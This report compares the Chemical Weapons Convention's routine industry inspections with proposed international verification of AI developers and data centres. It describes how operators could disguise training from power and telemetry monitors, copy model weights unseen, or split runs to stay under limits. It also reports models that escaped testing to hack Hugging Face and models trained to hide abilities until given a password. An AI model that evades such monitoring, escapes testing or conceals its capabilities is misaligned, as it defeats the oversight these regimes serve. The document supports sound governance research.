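# Routine Industry Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a Template for AI

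## How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans its member countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, 193 countries have joined, known as States Parties, and four have not: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty.

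As part of that work, OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, without any accusation against the owner, to check that nobody there is making weapons or supplying a weapons program. The CWC is the main example of an international body routinely inspecting private firms to keep a civilian technology out of weapons, and an obvious precedent for anyone who wants international inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) companies.

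### Why a weapons ban had to reach civilian plants

After the two sides in the First World War fought with 17 toxic agents, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war. It still allowed countries to make and store them, and the major powers continued to do so through the Cold War. Talks on a full ban began in Geneva in the early 1970s and did not end until September 1992.

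A ban on production is much harder to check than a limit on missiles. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory agency of the US Congress, explained that reconnaissance satellites are of little help because chemical weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't require a large, specialized and costly industrial base. A country can make chemical agents with equipment that is on general sale, and nearly all the ingredients have civilian uses in pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints. The agency's example was thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that can be turned into mustard agent in a single reaction. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, is now a bulk industrial chemical. The OPCW's brochure *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014) describes it as a starting material for polyurethane and polycarbonate plastics.

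A treaty that covered only military sites would have left open the easiest way to cheat. A government could have destroyed its stockpile in front of inspectors and then made new weapons in a pesticide factory. But civilian industry was far too big to watch closely. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, with about a third of the world's production capacity by the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate. Earlier treaties offered little guidance for inspecting so many plants. A 1987 missile treaty let Soviet and later Russian teams inspect two contractor-run plants in the United States, and nuclear safeguards applied to a relatively small number of civilian facilities. Most of the CWC's rules for industry are ways to divide limited attention among thousands of plants, almost none of which make weapons.

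### The general purpose criterion

The same chemical can be a solvent or a weapon ingredient, so the negotiators could not simply ban a list of substances. Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, treats toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

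This rule is called the general purpose criterion. *Chemical Weapons*, from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, gives the example of chlorine, which treats drinking water but can also serve as a choking agent. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists and is legal at a waterworks, but it is a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell. Of the two conditions, intent matters morally, but quantity is the one an outsider can check. An inspector cannot see what a plant manager means to do with 40 tonnes of a precursor, but can compare that amount with the plant's orders.

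The criterion also keeps the ban from going out of date. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the drafters meant the definition to cover unknown and future toxic chemicals as well as familiar ones. The treaty's lists identify the chemicals subject to declarations and inspections, but the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states explicitly that they do not define chemical weapons. The CWC's ban therefore covers a much wider range of chemicals than its routine checks do.

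### Article VI and the OPCW's organs

The provisions on companies are in Article VI, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, whose text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The article gives each State Party the right to make, acquire, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In exchange, each State Party must ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else, declare the relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of joining and every year after that, and give inspectors access. Inspectors must avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activity and protect confidential information, and countries must apply these rules without hampering economic or technological development.

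The Convention places all of these duties on governments. A company must follow its own country's law, such as the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and deals with a National Authority, the government office that collects declarations and accompanies inspectors.

The OPCW has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, governs the organization and adopts its budget. An Executive Council of 41 elected members supervises the work between the Conference's sessions. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a Director-General. It receives the declarations, picks the sites and employs the inspectors. The treaty gave these organs some control over how fast industry inspections expanded. For the first three years, the Secretariat had to give priority to plants handling the riskier dual-use chemicals. Inspections of general chemical plants were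 to begin in the fourth year unless the Conference decided otherwise, with a report from the Director-General on experience so far.

### Three schedules and a catch-all

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists called Schedules, based on how useful each chemical is for weapons and how much of it the civilian economy needs.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons, plus close relatives and final-stage precursors. These chemicals, which include nerve agents and mustard, have little or no other use. Part VI of the Verification Annex, *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, limits each country to one tonne of them in total at any time, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything. Few companies handle these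 chemicals. The UK government reports that no industrial facility in the country makes them in quantities that require declaration.

Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part VII divides it into part A, the toxic chemicals, and part B, their precursors. One chemical in part A is marked with a star and has a much lower threshold. US regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identify it as BZ, an incapacitating agent. Schedule 3, covered in Part VIII, contains former weapons and precursors that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene was used as a weapon in the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 and gets light treatment because the plastics industry depends on it.

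The last category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), is not defined by a list of chemicals. It covers plants that make no Schedule chemical in declarable amounts but make a lot of other organic chemicals, so their equipment could probably make more dangerous ones. Industry itself had pushed for something similar. In June 1991 the main US chemical trade association and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to subject every plant capable of making agents or precursors to random inspection, not just plants making dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this would spread the burden more evenly across countries and prevent cheats from hiding production in ordinary plants. The negotiators adopted only part of the proposal. US officials worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing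 countries worried about the effect on their young chemical industries.

Part IX, *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, sets lower declaration thresholds for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in the classic nerve and mustard agents. It exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The thresholds below are annual amounts that a site must exceed.

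| Category | Example and civilian use | Declaration threshold | Verification threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Saxitoxin: diagnostic kits for shellfish poisoning | 100 g at a facility; any amount if for protective purposes | None: every declared facility is open to inspection |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ: pharmaceutical research | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | PFIB: no real use, but a by-product of making fluoropolymers | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
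| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol: inks, dyes, textiles | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene: polyurethane and polycarbonate plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, general | Formaldehyde: resins and glues | 200 tonnes of all unlisted organic chemicals at the site | The same 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Malathion: insecticide | 30 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant |

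What counts toward a declaration threshold also differs between schedules. For Schedule 2 chemicals, production, processing and consumption all count, and a site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or plans to exceed it next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, in the past year or the coming one. A company that buys 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turns it into something else therefore does not have to make a plant-site declaration for it.

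The OPCW knows about plants between the two thresholds but does not routinely inspect them. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. For general OCPFs the two thresholds are the same, so every declared plant is eligible for inspection.

The purpose of a visit also depends on the category. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check the declared amounts and look for diversion to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, they check that activities are consistent with the declaration and, in particular, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. This focus is narrower than the treaty's ban. A firm that made any amount of a new nerve agent unlike anything on the lists would violate the treaty, but inspectors at a Schedule 3 site or OCPF would mainly look for chemicals already on Schedule 1.

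### One plant through a year

An imaginary British factory makes about 500 tonnes a year of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in detergents, cosmetics and cement. By 2 November 2026, at least 60 days before the new year, the UK must tell the OPCW which plants expect to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in 2027, so the company has to give the National Authority its forecast before then. The declaration contains the site's name, owner and address, the chemical, the purpose of production, and a range instead of an exact figure, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If the company decides in June to make a second Schedule 3 chemical above the 30-tonne threshold, the UK must declare that at least five days before production starts. Because the factory makes more than 200 tonnes, it can be selected for inspection. The Secretariat selects sites at random, weighted by geography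 and by what it knows about each plant, and most likely won't select this one. If it does, the UK gets at least 120 hours' notice and the National Authority telephones the company at once. A small team arrives with government escorts, tours the plant and compares what it finds with the declaration. The inspection can last up to 24 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. Whether or not the factory is inspected, the UK must report by 30 March 2028 what it actually produced in 2027.

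### Routine and challenge inspections

The visit to the triethanolamine factory would be a routine inspection. The declaration alone makes the site eligible, without any allegation of a violation. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, in which a State Party that suspects another of a violation asks the OPCW to inspect a specific site anywhere in that country, declared or not. For a challenge inspection, the UK's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016, since revised), tells them to expect only 12 hours' notice and a larger team that may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to.

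Under the Convention, routine inspections cover the sites that governments declare, and challenge inspections cover the rest. No State Party had requested a challenge inspection when the UK last revised its guide, although the UK and others have held practice ones with the OPCW. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected challenge inspections to be rare at declared plants, because it thought a government would hardly "waste" one on a site that inspectors could visit anyway. That does not explain why nobody has used one on an undeclared site, which is the case they were designed for. The CWC's experience with private industry therefore comes from routine inspections of declared sites.

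### AI developers, cloud providers and compute

An AI inspectorate would care most about two kinds of company, AI developers and cloud providers. A developer trains models by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the program performs well. A cloud provider owns data centers full of specialized chips and rents them out, often to AI developers. Some companies do both. Developers use and cloud providers supply compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴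 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4 million hours for this, so a developer might use 10,000 chips for about 17 days. Compute is an attractive basis for inspections because, like tonnes of a chemical, it is a quantity that a company can declare and somebody else can try to check.

As of December 2026, no binding treaty provides for international inspection of AI companies, and AI counterparts to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, declarations and inspectors exist only as proposals. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It relies on each country's own oversight and on reports to the other parties, and creates no inspectorate. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and assess the risks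 of their most advanced models, but those commitments were voluntary and gave no international body a right of entry.

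## What inspectors could verify about a general-purpose technology

Designers of inspections for AI companies first have to decide what inspectors should find out, because thresholds, forms and access rights all follow from that. Under the CWC, inspections of industrial sites aim to confirm that activity matches the declaration and that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present. At Schedule 2 sites, they also aim to confirm that the chemicals are not diverted to weapons. At a phosgene plant, which falls under Schedule 3, OPCW inspectors do not have to establish where the phosgene went.

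*Lessons learned from industry inspections*, a guide from BIS, the US agency that escorts OPCW teams around American plants, explains how inspectors pursue these aims. At a Schedule 2 site, they ask for a material balance covering the current year and the previous three. At a Schedule 3 site or OCPF, they only need to confirm that output fell within the declared range, so spot checks of production logs, maintenance records or utility reports are usually enough. To rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, they can take samples, and they also look for signs that people on the site handle something very toxic, such as decontamination equipment, emergency shelters, blast protection or a clinic ready to treat exposure. Many legitimate plants have some of these for good reasons, which staff may have to explain to the inspectors.

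Inspectors do almost all of this by comparing a log with a declaration or a sample with a list, and they do not have to decide whether the plant is dangerous.

### AI counterparts to the CWC's aims

An AI agreement could borrow the same aims, though some of them fit better than others.

| CWC aim | AI counterpart | Evidence inspectors could collect | Judgment needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity matches the declaration | The company used the amount of compute it declared | Chip counts, electricity use, job logs | Little |
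| Activity matches the declaration | The chips did the declared kind of work | Power patterns, network traffic | Little, unless the operator disguises the work |
| No undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | No prohibited training run | Logs, saved versions of the model, repeats of parts of the run | Little for a compute limit, a lot for a ban on a capability |
| No diversion of Schedule 2 chemicals | The model runs only with its required safeguards | Software, records of requests and answers | Whether the safeguards work |

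The amount of compute is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip can perform only a limited number of operations in an hour. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggested estimating a data center's total operations from the electricity it draws, but warned that such a coarse measurement might catch only large violations.

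Electricity use can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly compute and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their power use drops by about 30% in each pause. Inference, which is running a finished model for users, has no such steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this difference to look for training with a single power meter on a whole facility. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that took at least two readings a second.

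An operator could try to hide training by breaking up its rhythm. The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found varied the amount of work between pauses, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87% of these runs, and in a small training experiment the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result. Because the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, an honest company running a large batch of model tests might set it off. The researchers plan to measure real training on many chips but do not yet have the hardware.

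Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28–69%. The hardest disguise to catch mixed small updates to a model with ordinary inference. A detector that had not seen this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

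Chips also report their power use and temperature, and collecting these readings adds no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on average, but with only about 43% accuracy when the training was disguised in the way hardest to detect. The bigger weakness, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, is that the operator's own software collects the readings and could replay old ones.

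These methods can show that a training run took place, but not what was trained. If an agreement banned training runs above a certain number of FLOP, inspectors could add up the compute from power data and company logs. Wasil and colleagues thought that data-center inspections would probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips kept activity logs. OPCW inspectors can visit a plant's waste-handling areas and take samples, whereas a server that finished a training run last month looks the same as one that did not. If the agreement instead banned models with a particular capability, such as designing pathogens, logs would not show whether a model had it. Somebody would have to test the model and decide what score counts as dangerous.

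Inspectors could only partly verify a required safeguard. If developers had to block requests for help with making weapons, an inspector could confirm from the software and usage records that the filter was running. The inspector would have to judge whether it would stop a determined user, and the answer could change as soon as somebody found a way around it.

### The general-purpose objection

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, object that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. In their view, AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, likewise consider computing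 power much more dual-use than nuclear material or even the machines that make DNA.

The sarin comparison is a little misleading about the CWC. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and few companies handle anything on that list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the CWC model works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use, as it is with precursors and the plants that make them. A data center should therefore be compared not with a nerve-agent plant but with an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), such as an insecticide factory that could probably make much more dangerous chemicals.

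The CWC deals with such factories by limiting what inspectors have to determine. During the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site, inspectors do assess how easily its owner could convert it to produce and store toxic chemicals. But they use this assessment to decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect the site in future, and being easy to convert is not a violation.

An AI agreement could do the same. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical deal between the United States and China that would require both to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Inspectors would check records and power meters for undeclared runs, and separate evaluators would assess the danger of each declared model. The reply to the objection is a good one for this kind of agreement.

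The template is much weaker for an agreement that bans dangerous capabilities. An OCPF inspection can end with a chemical test, and a nerve agent in the sample is strong evidence of a violation whatever the owner says. Nobody has a comparable list of forbidden models, and useful and dangerous skills overlap, so a model that is good at repairing software is likely to be good at finding its security holes. The size of a training run would not identify a forbidden model the way a chemical formula identifies a nerve agent, because companies also use large runs to make their ordinary products.

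An inspector would also have less to see at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. A factory that switches from insecticide to nerve agent needs ways to keep its workers alive, and these are among the signs on BIS's list. A developer can switch from drug design to cyberattack by loading different data onto the same chips. Guards and locked rooms would not reveal the switch, because they would be there anyway to protect the model weights.

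### Where models differ from chemicals

The CWC's check for diversion works because chemicals cannot be copied. If a company ships five tonnes of thiodiglycol, its tanks hold five tonnes less, so a secret shipment leaves a gap in the accounts. Secretly copying a model leaves no such gap, because the original stays where it was. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data center, could carry that out of the building in 16 seconds. Compute behaves more like a chemical, because a chip used all day for a secret run cannot also be used for a declared one that day. Inspectors therefore have a good reason to check for diverted chip-hours instead of diverted models.

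Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a device to make secret copying harder. It would sit on every link between a data center and the outside and record a fingerprint of all the traffic. The company would keep the traffic itself, and an auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data checked in a secure facility. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Someone would still have to watch the building for other ways data could leave, and judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

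Copying also makes timing more important. Daley notes that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. An AI inspectorate that arrived months after the run, with the CWC's five days' notice, would often be too late to act.

The link between quantity and danger is also less stable for compute than for chemicals. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard agent today as it did in 1997, but the same amount of compute makes a better model each year because developers keep finding more efficient methods. An operator can also get better results from a finished model by letting it do more computing before it answers. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the line between training and inference may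 stop being a reliable boundary for regulators, and finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. A power meter that detected training perfectly would be of little help if the dangerous gains came from inference.

Much of the harm from a model depends on what people do with it after release. The CWC has a similar problem, since a customer can misuse a chemical that the manufacturer made honestly, but the customer uses the chemical up. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can copy the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it on hardware that no inspector knows about. Although inspectors can watch a country destroy a stockpile of mustard agent, they have no way to confirm that every copy of a published model is gone. Inspections of open-weight models therefore have to happen before release to be of much use.

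A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. A data center doing a twentieth of a prohibited run may look ordinary, because the run breaks the limit only in total, whereas even a small sarin plant contains sarin. Inspectors would need to find all the sites and add up records from different companies, perhaps in countries that do not want to help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a developer divided 100,000 of these chips equally among 20 sites, each would use only about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of verification do.

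### The six-layer proposal

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined which of these things a verifier could check, drawing on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They limited themselves to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. For work on that scale, a verifier has to establish four things:

- The company did the computing it declared.
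- That computing followed the rules.
- Its declared data centers did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

The proposal describes six layers of verification. Each should eventually be able to cover all four points on its own, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they run | Needs research; existing features are probably breakable |
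| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Needs research; would fit existing chips, but with a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
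| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on a narrow, agreed range of topics | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already exists |

The verification layers that could start soonest depend on people, whereas the OPCW's routine inspections rely heavily on records, equipment and samples. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable these layers would be, because a government could give secret work to a small, carefully vetted group. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people who know what a company is training.

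The technical layers would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in chips have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If inspectors found that the chips already in use were too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid some of this problem because the verifier can choose a trusted supplier. But verifiers would still have to infer what a chip did from external measurements, and a small secret job could fit inside the margin of error. A company might also fake the evidence that it did the training it declared, so researchers need better ways to test that evidence. The task in the 2026 power experiments was to tell training from inference, which Baker and colleagues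 think is too coarse to complete any of the four checks.

Testing a declared model without exposing it is somewhat further along. In a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-technology group OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware for confidential safety evaluations. Choosing the tests is the hard part. Baker and colleagues caution that a FLOP limit or a maximum benchmark score may not capture what a government wants to prevent, and they leave writing better rules to others. They also doubt that any agreement could hold a fixed compute limit forever. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before better chips and training methods let others build the same thing.

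*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would deal with gaps in verification by requiring owners to switch off their chips wherever inspectors cannot be confident that nobody is using them for prohibited work. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same last resort when they conclude that monitoring known sites is technically sufficient. The CWC is much less strict with industry. It does not make an insecticide factory close because its equipment could also make nerve agents, and Article VI requires governments to avoid hampering economic development. AI companies would probably find the CWC's approach much easier to accept, but it would leave more uncertainty about what their chips are doing.

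## Sorting AI activities into tiers

An inspectorate that doesn't switch off every chip it is unsure about has to decide which chips and models need the most attention. Under the CWC, inspectors divide their attention among three Schedules and the OCPF category, and the negotiators wrote down their reasons for putting a chemical on one Schedule rather than another.

### What puts a chemical on a Schedule

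The OPCW's Annex on Chemicals gives four things to consider when assigning a chemical to a Schedule: how toxic it is, how close it is to a finished weapon, whether anyone has made or used it as one, and how much of it civilian industry produces. They are not a formula, so a chemical can meet some of the criteria for one Schedule and still be placed on another.

A chemical's Schedule depends more on how close it is to a weapon than on how toxic it is. All three Schedules cover chemicals with "lethal or incapacitating toxicity", and the wording only softens from properties that "would" enable use as a weapon (Schedule 1) to "could" (Schedule 2) and "might" (Schedule 3). Schedules 1 and 2 both include precursors for the last stage of making an agent, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals used earlier, to make some of those precursors.

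Civilian use often seems to determine which schedule a chemical is on. Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, is a single reaction away from mustard agent, but it is on Schedule 2, presumably because Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

The Schedules also list whole families of chemicals, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in its guide for escorts. Every chemical in a listed family is covered unless the Annex exempts it, so a chemist can't avoid Schedule 1 by swapping one side group for another.

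Duties get stricter with each tier, from declaring a range of output for Schedule 3 chemicals to staying within a national limit of one tonne for Schedule 1 chemicals. The strictest rules apply to chemicals that industry hardly needs, so they are easy to obey.

An agreement could sort AI models by whether they give serious help with a weapon, how much more work an attacker would need to do, and how many people use them for ordinary purposes. But while Schedule 1 chemicals have few civilian uses, the most capable models are the ones that companies most want to sell. Their danger would place them on Schedule 1, but their civilian use would place them on Schedule 3. A one-tonne limit on nerve agents costs the chemical industry almost nothing, whereas a similar limit on the best models would restrict the AI industry's main product.

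Most proposals for AI tiers sort by the compute used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or the size of the computing facility.

### Training compute

Laws and proposals use training compute more than any other measure, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that a rule about capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training or releasing it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. With compute, they have to book chips for weeks or months, and can estimate the total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. A cloud provider can work out an upper limit from the chip-hours it rented out, and inspectors can compare both figures with electricity use.

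Training compute also varies enough between models to sort them into tiers. Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times more. A high threshold would therefore exempt almost all developers. In 2024, Belfield thought that international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies.

A developer could try to stay below the compute limit by splitting a training run. It could spread the run over several sites, or stop just below the limit, save the model, and continue under the name of a second run. In principle, counting all the compute that has gone into a model closes this loophole. A developer could also dispute what counts as one operation. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a company might want to count each 8-bit operation as half. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent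 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prevents this by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, often using some text generated by the large model. Suppose the small model has 10 billion weights and is trained on 5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a large model with 500 billion weights generated 100 billion of those tokens, at about two operations per weight per token, that took another 10²³ FLOP. The total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/250 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run that might have produced the large model. The small model would be weaker than the large one but probably better than expected from its own compute.

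The EU's AI Act, which covers AI models sold in Europe, deals with part of this. Its recitals count the generation of synthetic training data toward a model's total. In the example, this adds the 10²³ FLOP but still leaves the small model far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant of a larger model remains a general-purpose model if the larger one met the test. The Act's basic duties therefore still apply, but this alone doesn't put the variant in the higher tier. An international agreement could go further and treat distilled models like the chemical families, keeping each one in its teacher's tier until tests showed that it belonged lower. Inspectors would then have to find out which model was the teacher, which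 is difficult if the developer collected the text through an ordinary customer account.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can add a dangerous skill or strip out safeguards with very little compute. The draft treaty has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The drafters thought it feasible to prevent large modifications of existing models, but not their use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are looser. A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Belfield's figure for training GPT-4.

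### Tested capability

Tests get around most of these tricks because they measure what the finished model can do, regardless of where the ability came from. The developer, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or a private evaluator could run the tests. The drawback is that evaluators can grade the final model only once it exists, although they can test versions saved during training. *An International Agreement* favors limits on capabilities in principle but limits compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

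Waiting for the tests is itself risky. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. A tier that applied only at release would have come too late for those models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for a stricter version of a state law it had opposed.

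A dishonest developer could submit an early or weakened version of its model, train it to fail the test, or add skills afterward. Researchers have trained models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that even when the developer is honest, tests can only look for dangers somebody has thought of, so it uses compute as the main trigger.

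Several developers already sort their models by capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. This is a sensible answer to the timing problem if the developer notices soon enough that a model is becoming Critical. Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels for particular kinds of harm.

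These levels show that companies can attach duties to test results, but each company writes its own scale and mostly grades its own work. The grading is also uncertain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of protection because it could not rule out that the model needed it. In a chemical inspection, it would be odd to treat a drum's contents as a Schedule 1 chemical because nobody could show that they were something else. For AI, assigning the higher tier when in doubt may be the only prudent rule, and an agreement would have to specify how much doubt is enough to require it.

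### Size of the facility

A government could register a data center months before anyone trains a model there, because the owner first needs land, a power connection and thousands of chips. Tax inspectors, power companies and chip sellers have records that could confirm its size. A tier based on data center size is the closest parallel to the OCPF category.

Proposed thresholds for computing clusters differ by a factor of thousands. *Toward a Global Regime* mentions 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters of that size. The draft treaty would register and monitor any cluster with more than the computing power or memory of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. This limit is meant to be one that private individuals would rarely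 reach and that still makes large runs on unmonitored chips very slow. Sixteen H100s at full capacity need about a week for 10²² FLOP and would need about two years for 10²⁴.

Owners could respond by building many small clusters. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job. Twenty-one clusters of 16 H100s in different buildings could do a prohibited 10²⁴ run in 90 days, assuming they used 40% of their capacity and lost no speed to the slow links between them. The chips would cost about $10 million. This would plainly break the rules, but no inspector would have a reason to visit any of the buildings. In practice the slow links would slow the training somewhat, but a limit on cluster size will become less effective as distributed training becomes more efficient.

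Another weakness of the facility line is that it doesn't account for how a site is used. A site with 100,000 chips could be training a highly dangerous model or answering questions about recipes.

### Lines in law and in drafts

| Rule | Line | What happens above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | The model counts as a systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
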